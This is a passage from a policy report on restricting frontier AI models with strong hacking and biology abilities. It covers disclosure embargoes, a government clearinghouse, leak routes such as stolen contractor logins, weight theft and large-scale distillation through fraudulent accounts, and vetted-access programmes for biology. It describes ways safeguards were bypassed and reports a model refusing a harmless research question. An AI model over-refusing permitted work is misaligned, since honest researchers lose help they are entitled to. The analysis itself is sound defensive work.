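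Before sending a project many findings, Anthropic tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. It also includes a draft fix where it can, and offers free scanning to critical open-source projects. These measures are sensible, but slower reporting only moves the delay to an earlier stage. In November, more than 28,000 candidate flaws had been neither checked by a firm nor reported to a maintainer. Anthropic also lacked the capacity to report some confirmed flaws. The countdown to disclosure starts only when a maintainer gets a report, so a flaw can wait in Anthropic's queue indefinitely while others discover it. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

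Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by founder Katie Moussouris, proposes changing who pays for repairs. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, wants governments to fund open-source maintainers, consider making commercial vendors liable for flaws, and require companies to spend part of their profits on the open-source code they use. Funding maintainers would help soonest, while liability would take longer but give companies a lasting reason to help repair the open-source code in their products.

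### Three earlier cases of selective notice

Telling some defenders about a danger before others is an old practice. In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could send a DNS server forged answers until one contained the ID number of the server's question, and then redirect everyone who used that server. On 31 March, Kaminsky met 15 other experts at Microsoft to plan a response. The main makers of DNS software got early notice, but most of the companies and internet providers that ran the servers did not.

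On 8 July, the makers together released fixes that made servers send questions from random ports, so an attacker had to guess a second number. This made the attack far harder without revealing exactly how it worked. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until he gave a talk in August. Some objected that he was asking them to take the danger on trust. On 21 July, one of them published a good guess, and a security firm that knew the details accidentally posted them. The details had stayed secret for almost four months after the March meeting, but server operators had only 13 days to install the fixes before the details came out, instead of the month Kaminsky had wanted.

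Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys. A Google researcher found it by 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook also learned of it before the public did. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. A Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, then found the same flaw independently, and OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, sooner than it had planned.

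The flaw stayed secret for 17 days. Many companies, including Amazon, Yahoo and Cisco, got no advance warning, and some Linux distributors had to prepare updates when attackers could already read about the flaw. Critics asked why a few companies had received help through personal contacts while others that served millions of people had not. After installing the fix, careful operators also had to replace their servers' private keys, because an attacker might already have copied them.

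Spectre and Meltdown were processor flaws that could let one program read another's secrets. Google's Project Zero team told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre in June 2017, and about Meltdown soon afterwards. Project Zero made a rare exception to its 90-day disclosure deadline, as Silvanovich notes. The chip makers brought in large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, along with some Linux developers. The group planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, whose developers work in public, and the press broke the story a week early.

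The flaws had stayed secret for about seven months. Smaller cloud companies had no warning, and the developers of the operating system FreeBSD heard only in late December. US officials learned of the flaws from the public reports, and members of Congress complained when the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before the US government. Despite the long preparation, some early updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and Intel had to tell customers to stop installing them.

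In all three cases, it made sense to first tell the people who could write a fix. Most of the complaints were about how everyone else was treated. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes a similar complaint about Glasswing's original confidentiality terms, that they left smaller organisations exposed. A developer planning early access should decide in advance how it will choose recipients who cannot write fixes, and when it will warn those it leaves out. The three cases also show that secrets become harder to keep as more people work on the repair. Permanent groups that receive early warnings have the same problem, and Microsoft's programme for security companies has leaked.

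The embargo is a good precedent for handling each flaw that an early user finds, but a much less suitable one for restricting the model itself. An embargo keeps one flaw secret, and knowledge of that flaw loses most of its usefulness to attackers once people have installed the fix. A model's ability to find flaws is general, and no patch removes it. After the wolfSSL flaw was fixed, the next model could still find flaws elsewhere. An embargo also ends when everyone gets the fix, while restricted access has no natural end, so those left out may wait much longer for help.

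A restricted model is easier to protect than an undisclosed flaw in one respect, because describing the model's abilities doesn't give other people access to them. A single careless post can give away a flaw, as happened with DNS.

### The federal clearinghouse

Glasswing and similar programmes create thousands of small embargoes at once, often for software that many organisations share. In June, Executive Order 14409 directed the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help coordinate them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Treasury must work with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, and companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, check the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent and help distribute fixes.

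The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. White House (2026) announced that it would use existing government authorities and resources and had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but did not say how many. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that the government had still said very little about how it would work.

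Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center. Software analyses and ranks them, and the centre's staff then consider whether to coordinate disclosure. The centre has decades of experience, including with the DNS flaw in 2008. But Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that it lacked the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review, which would be a serious problem if software makers have only 30 days to fix the flaws.

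The clearinghouse can prevent duplicate work only among its participants. Independent researchers will keep scanning what they choose and reporting directly to maintainers. Three private projects also overlap with it: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Athena from the security firm Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned to warn people about vulnerabilities. The Treasury has close ties to the large banks that used Mythos early, but little experience working with software maintainers.

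A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract hackers. Some companies may hesitate to contribute because the National Security Agency is involved and governments sometimes keep flaws for their own use. The clearinghouse could lower both risks by collecting only the reports that need national coordination and deleting the technical details once a fix is out.

It may be most useful for helping people decide what to fix first. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials may know which industries hostile states are targeting, and they can warn a water utility that is unlikely to read an open-source project's advisories. Moussouris cautions that a hospital and a bank will not always need the same fixes first, so central advice cannot replace local judgement. She also recommends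 measuring repair rates and times before and after the programme starts, to show whether it has helped.

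## Preventing leaks from the restricted group

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only if attackers cannot get the model, or the software flaws it has found, some other way. A developer can close a stolen account in minutes, but nobody can recall an exploit that has spread or a stolen copy of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it.

### What can leak

| What leaks | Likely route | Sign that it has happened | Main defence |
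|---|---|---|---|
| Login access | A stolen password or API key, or an approved user who shares an account | Use from unfamiliar devices, or for work the account's owner does not do | Named accounts, hardware keys and API keys that expire quickly |
| The flaws found | An employee of a partner, or a break-in at any organisation that stores the reports | Exploit code or attacks that match a private report | Fewer recipients, less detail and faster fixes |
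| Knowledge that a capability exists | An exposed draft, a talkative employee or the developer's own announcement | Press coverage | Ordinary care with documents |
| The model's weights | An intruder or insider at the developer or a company that hosts the model | Unusually large data transfers, or a copy that appears elsewhere | Keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems |
| Abilities copied through the model's answers | Huge numbers of requests from fraudulent accounts | Many similar requests from linked accounts, all aimed at one skill | Identity checks, usage limits and detection across accounts |

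The theft of a model's weights would be the worst of these leaks, because a thief with enough computing power could use the model as if it were open-weight.

An attacker with a stolen login can use the model until somebody notices, which can take weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI API keys while breaking into companies, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This case did not involve a restricted model. A seven-day limit like the one on keys in the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have cut the criminals' access to a week at most, unless they could also steal each new key.

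The existence of a capability is hard to keep secret, but leaking it usually does the least damage, because a rival who learns that the goal is achievable still has to build the model.

### The exposed draft and the contractor's login

Details of Mythos leaked in March, before the model itself did, when a security lapse at Anthropic left them in a publicly accessible database. The leaked material included a draft blog post in which Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Nolan reports that shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, then fell 5% to 11%.

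The draft did not give anyone access to the model, and Anthropic published much the same claims itself in April, so the exposure probably helped attackers very little. It was still embarrassing for a company that was about to ask others to guard its secrets.

The next leak involved the model itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by using that person's login and information from a data breach at the AI training company Mercor.

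Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that the group had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised use through a supplier's systems. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The contractor's job was to evaluate models, so counting only Glasswing's partners would have missed this route. A developer needs to count everyone who can reach the model, including suppliers and its own testers. The group also avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape notice. Alerts triggered only by dangerous requests would have missed these users, but checking who was logging in, and from where, might have found them.

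In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, estimates that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and considers a leak nearly inevitable in a group that large. He also concludes that China must already have breached the model, but this is a guess, because an insider's login helped the users who leaked Mythos, and a foreign intelligence agency would need its own way in.

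### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The answers are more useful for training if they include the original model's reasoning, because the new model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

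Copying on this scale leaves a pattern of repeated requests, even when each request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes variations of one data analysis request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

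The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo to government departments, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. Under the memo, the government will tell AI companies about the tactics and actors it sees, help them coordinate and develop good practice, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign companies accountable (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). The memo imposed no penalties. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026).

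In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies by name and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies value distillation but much weaker evidence of how much it improved any particular model.

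Restricted access seems to protect a model against this kind of copying. Between its February disclosure and September, Anthropic found campaigns by seven Chinese companies, but it found no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Fraudulent accounts are much harder to create for a programme that checks every member than for a public model.

Limits on staff numbers also help. If each of the 75 people allowed on a team in Anthropic's Red Team tier sent 200 requests a day, the team would need more than seven months to send the 3.4 million requests that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, which leaves plenty of time to notice. But it would need only ten days to send the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek, so a developer cannot rely on volume alone to expose a dishonest member.

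A public version of the same model is easier to copy. The three agencies concluded that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. Fable's cyber safeguards do not fully prevent dangerous abilities from being copied. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over.

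Kimi K3's result in the joint British and American test on Chrome flaws is mildly reassuring, because it fell far short of the best models. This fits Kratsios's statement, quoted by Asia Times, that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Anthropic's researchers compared with Mythos Preview, is a more worrying case. Anthropic reports that Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model. If this account is right, Fable's safeguards worked, and Z.ai switched to models with weaker ones. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and nobody outside Z.ai knows how much the copied answers contributed to GLM-5.3. But the case suggests that a developer can lose part of its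 head start through a rival's public model even if it guards its own restricted model perfectly.

Developers could detect more of these campaigns by telling each other what they have seen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", and that sharing information could help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Part of the reason they don't share more is that antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other. Just Security recommends a policy statement like one from 2014, in which US antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share cybersecurity information. This would be an easy improvement, since companies could exchange technical signs of an attack without discussing prices or customers.

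### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

The closest precedent for a restricted group is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which Microsoft created in 2008. It gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so they can prepare their antivirus software or firewalls to block attacks while customers install Microsoft's fix.

In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people control a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines, though it knew of none that let attackers take them over. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Microsoft, 2012), the company said the code appeared to match information it had given to MAPP members. The code had turned up on a Chinese-language forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From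 Vulnerability-Sharing Group*.

Seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had strengthened its controls. But Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or what the company had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether DPTech had leaked the code deliberately or through carelessness, which made it harder for other members to learn from the case.

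The programme came under suspicion again in July 2025, when attackers broke into many organisations' SharePoint servers, which store and share documents. The attackers used a variant of a flaw Microsoft had patched earlier that month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). The attack affected only servers that organisations ran themselves and gave the intruders full access to the stored content. The victims included at least two US federal agencies, according to a Washington Post report that Krebs cites.

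Microsoft investigated whether a leak from MAPP had led to the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). A leak is plausible, but the attacks alone do not prove one, because attackers can also find a flaw on their own or find a variant by studying an earlier fix.

Without waiting for public proof, Microsoft limited early notice for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that about a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP. They remained members, but would now receive a general written description of each flaw when Microsoft published the fix, instead of in advance, and would no longer get code demonstrating how to exploit it.

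Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, called the change positive "if a bit late", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025). The reasoning behind the change is sound, because a non-disclosure agreement cannot free a company from a legal duty to tell its government. Expelling members one at a time would therefore not have removed the problem. However, the restricted companies must now build their protections when attackers can already study the fix, so their customers wait longer for protection even if the company never leaked anything.

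A developer of a restricted model can copy the practice of giving members different levels of detail. For example, it could share details of a flaw and a suggested patch with everyone responsible for the software, and a working exploit only with the few people who must test the repair. This matters more for Mythos than it did for MAPP because attackers could use a leaked report for much longer. MAPP members usually learned of a flaw shortly before its fix was released, but most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported still have no fix.

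### How the risk grows with the group

Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a group has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a leak in a year. The chance that none of the group's *n* members causes a leak is then 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The first row of the table shows the result for groups about the size of Project Glasswing in April and after its June expansion, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

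| Illustrative assumption | Chance of a leak, 50 members | Chance of a leak, 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% risk per member, over a year | 22% | 63% |
| The same risk, over six months | 12% | 39% |
| Half of each member's risk comes from one shared supplier, over a year | 12% | 40% |
| 0.125% risk per member, over a year | 6% | 22% |

Assuming that members' risks are independent is unrealistic because members often use the same cloud companies, login services and contractors. In the third row, a shared supplier has a 0.25% chance of a breach that exposes every member at once, and each member has a separate 0.25% risk. Each member's total risk is still about 0.5%, but leaks now tend to happen together, so more years have no leak. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one leak but badly understates the chance of a very large one. With a shared supplier, all 200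 members are exposed together in one year out of 400, which would practically never happen if the risks were independent.

The 0.5% figure could also be wrong, and correcting for shared risks would not fix that. Mythos Preview reached unauthorised users on the day it was announced, through a company outside the partner list, so a developer should not treat 63% as an upper limit.

These percentages matter more for stolen weights than for stolen logins. One stolen copy of the weights is enough to end the restriction, so the chance of at least one leak is the right measure. Each stolen login does separate damage, and the developer can disable it, so the expected number of leaks is more informative for logins. In the first row, that number rises from one every four years with 50 members to one a year with 200.

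The last row shows that a developer can expand the group without increasing the total risk if it reduces the risk from each member. If each member's risk falls by three-quarters, a group of 200 has about the same total risk as the original 50.

### What the countermeasures cost defenders

**Admitting fewer members** reduces the risk of stolen logins and leaked flaws, but it usually hurts defenders more than any other measure. Cutting the group from 200 members back to 50 would shut out 150 organisations, including many of the power, water and healthcare organisations that Anthropic added in June. A smaller group makes most sense when a single leak could do irreversible harm. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, it is usually better to secure each member's accounts first. Suppliers are an exception, because a developer can often remove a contractor's access when the work ends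 without taking anything from defenders.

If each person has a **named account**, the developer can see whose login was misused and close it without cutting off the whole organisation. Named accounts also make it easier to remove people who change jobs. They would not have stopped the forum member at Anthropic's contractor from logging in, but they could have shortened the investigation. The main drawback is inconvenience. A hospital under attack at night may need the model when its only approved user is asleep, so the developer should let organisations approve a few substitutes in advance.

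**Hardware keys.** A physical key protects against stolen passwords and makes it harder to share an account with people elsewhere. The keys cost a bank little but can be a nuisance for a volunteer. Losing one can lock out an honest user during an emergency, though registering a spare solves most of that problem. Hardware keys do not protect automated scans, which depend on API keys. Banning API keys closes this gap but prevents the continuous scanning that makes the model useful to large software projects.

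**Usage alerts.** Alerts can reveal a stolen account or a copying campaign that got past the login checks. They work best when they cover both dangerous requests and departures from an account's past behaviour. But security work is irregular. A team that discovers an intrusion may send thousands of requests at three in the morning, and an automatic suspension would cut it off when it most needs help. A quick call to a named contact is a better first response, unless the account seems to be attacking someone.

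The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This may be reasonable for a public model, but it is a bad idea in a programme for defenders. If the suspicion is wrong, a security team could receive a faulty analysis and unknowingly leave a flaw unfixed. A developer that suspects a member should openly limit or suspend the member's account.

**No sharing of weights.** Withholding the weights from members prevents a leak that nobody could reverse, and most defenders lose little because they can send requests to the developer's servers. The restriction mainly burdens organisations that cannot send their code outside, such as those with classified or isolated networks. Members also depend on the developer to keep the service running. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June, its users could not switch to a local copy. For most of them, preventing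 a leak is worth an occasional interruption. For an isolated network, the developer could run the model on hardware it controls at the customer's site, though each additional site is another place where someone could steal the weights.

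## Restricting biological capabilities

Defenders who get early access to a hacking model can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Biology has no equivalent repair. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. Testing and manufacturing took much longer, and Western regulators did not authorise a vaccine until December. Eleven months was a record for a new vaccine, but it is longer than the half-year head start that the developer of a cyber model can now expect.

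The vaccine makers of 2020 also knew which virus they were fighting, while defenders preparing for an attack don't know which pathogen they will face. They could use a model to search for dangerous biological designs, as security teams search for software flaws, but this would give them a list of dangers with no patches, and anyone who stole the list could use it. Better disease detection, cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment work against many pathogens, but they take years to put in place, and early access to a model does little to speed that up.

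In cybersecurity, a bank's security team can show which systems it is responsible for, but most people who want a model's help with biology are researchers, and their work can look like an attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

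A short head start for defenders therefore makes little sense in biology. Restriction is closer to a licensing system, which has to stay in place until defences improve or until equally capable models are freely available and restriction no longer works. Because that may take years, the harm to research matters more than it would in a programme like Project Glasswing.

### What the public can use

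Fable 5's safeguards covered almost all of biology at launch because Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could give malicious users significant help they could not get elsewhere. Refining the safeguards first would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose a very broad classifier, knowing it would catch many harmless requests.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, these changes cut the number of biology requests that Fable handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Students, doctors and patients asking about lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

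Researchers also run into limits on the Opus models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which a researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a method for removing human cells from patient samples, which makes microbes easier to detect. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and Quick scored its answer at 75%. He scored the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and DeepSeek's cost five cents. With one question and one judge, the test is weak evidence of which model is best at biology, but it shows that a refusal can delay an honest researcher without keeping the information from anyone.

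Opus 5.5 may be stricter because it has caught up with the restricted models in some areas. Anthropic reports that, on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, between Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. As public models reach the capability level that justified restricting the Mythos models, a developer has to restrict them too, and scientists lose the more permissive model they had been using instead.

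### What approved scientists can use

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards adjusted for research and development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company worked with the US government to build the programme and enrol its first participants. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Approval relaxes only the biology safeguards, so those against hacking stay in place. Grant-funded projects in Anthropic's rare-disease programme may also be eligible for exemptions if they run into the biology classifiers.

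OpenAI has separate access routes for its general and specialised models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models. An organisation must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institutional mission. Permitted uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The organisation must name a person to oversee access, have controls against misuse by insiders, and report suspected misuse or a compromised account within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

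The specialised family is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI launched in April for selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants complete a government ID check, and OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit and for strong governance and security, according to its *Request access*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research is for frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly. This is sensible if OpenAI has vetted Research customers more thoroughly, but a vetting mistake would also do the most harm in the Research tier.

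| Route | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anyone | Health questions, clinical support and biology education | Professional research requests go to Opus models |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with research safeguards | Other safeguards stay in place |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for approved biology | Only the uses described in the application |
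| Rosalind Discovery | Approved companies, institutions and US university labs | A specialised model for everyday research | Internal use only; stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Internal use only |

OpenAI also has a programme that resembles defender-first release. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, dates it to 29 May. The programme gives vetted developers of biodefence tools sponsored access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage those defenders". The programme can help people build better detection or treatments, but deploying these will take much longer than shipping a software patch.

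None of these routes permits work on biological weapons, which both companies ban for every user. The public descriptions of these routes do not list which research requests stay blocked after approval. A precise list would help people disguise forbidden work, but without one, a laboratory cannot easily tell whether approval is worth applying for.

### Specialised biological models

Some AI tools learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine researchers could use such a tool, and so could someone trying to design a more harmful variant. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants developers to manage access to tools that pose such risks.

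Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models in 2025 and found that only 3% had any safeguards. Academic groups make many of these models and publish the weights so that other scientists can check and build on their work. Many are also small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers, so a developer who wanted to control access would have to host the model and pay for the servers.

An alternative is to control the data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Anyone with the missing data can try to retrain a copy of the model on it, so this works best if the most sensitive data are also hard to get. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on such data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data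 into levels, with stricter controls at each higher level. Most existing data would stay open, and the controls would apply mainly to new experimental results that link a pathogen's genes to its dangerous properties.

### Whether models help novices or experts

AI models clearly help novices with written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biosecurity-related problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert results, they also beat experts who had only the internet. About 90% of the novices with AI models reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards.

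Anthropic found a smaller effect in 2025, when it asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Each group had about ten people or fewer, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The best evidence on whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work, rather than just plan it, is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong et al., *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet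 group.

These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

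There is less direct evidence on how much models help experts. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of them. The study did not measure how well experts do when using a model, but a model that outperforms specialists on their own subjects could probably help many of them.

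Newer models can also do work that experts value. Anthropic reports that when outside laboratories tested proteins designed by Mythos 5.1, nearly half attached to their targets, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. The company also ran an exercise with PhD-level biologists and AI experts to test whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but below the next risk tier in its safety policy.

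Together, the studies suggest that models help novices most with knowledge and planning, and that a lack of practical skill still holds many of them back. Someone who already has laboratory skills and equipment can do more with the same answer. Expertise is therefore a poor sign that an applicant is safe to admit, because it suggests a plausible use for the model but also means the applicant may be able to carry out a dangerous plan.

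Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a recent example of the problem. The requests came through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, and the researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work. Checks on their degrees or employers would probably have confirmed that they were real scientists.

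A developer should ask who supervises the research as well as who is doing it. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that universities and other research institutions vouch for their own scientists. The developer would also screen the model's outputs and watch for use that does not match the declared research. The paper argues that content filtering is poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. An institution that vouches for someone puts its own access at risk, so it has a reason to be careful. But a state with a weapons programme could have one of its own institutions vouch for the people working on it. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have such programmes.

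### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress responded with rules on transferring dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it extended the rules to possession and use. The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers dozens of pathogens and toxins, and more than 200 organisations are registered with it.

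A laboratory must register, name an official responsible for compliance, and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and the law bars people such as fugitives, those under indictment for serious crimes, and most citizens of countries the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also assess whether workers are suitable and continue to monitor them for warning signs. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

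An AI developer could copy much of this, especially the expiry dates, the responsible official, and the extra scrutiny for the highest tier. OpenAI already requires a named person to oversee access. But a private company cannot search FBI records, so it would need a government's help to check criminal histories or links to hostile states. That may be one reason to involve the US government in enrolment, as Anthropic did.

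The programme's main weakness is the trusted insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 letters. He died before a trial, and some scientists still dispute the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert a credentials check would have approved. The stricter monitoring introduced in 2012 for the most dangerous pathogens is partly a response to that case.

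Vetting also made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared anthrax and Ebola research before and after the new laws and found that each published paper took two to five times as much funding afterward. Some of the increase probably came from the surge in funding after 2001, which laboratories could not immediately turn into results. Even so, a developer should expect the paperwork to deter some scientists who would have used a restricted model well.

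The rules restrict possession of pathogens but not access to information about them, so they offer little guidance on what approved users may do with a model's answers.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the full papers would get them through a restricted system.

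No system existed for sharing the papers only with approved scientists, and officials struggled to design one. They would have had to decide which scientists qualified in every country where the virus was circulating, and trust all of them not to pass the papers on. Restricted sharing also created a legal problem, because US export rules largely exempt published research but may cover a paper that goes only to selected foreigners.

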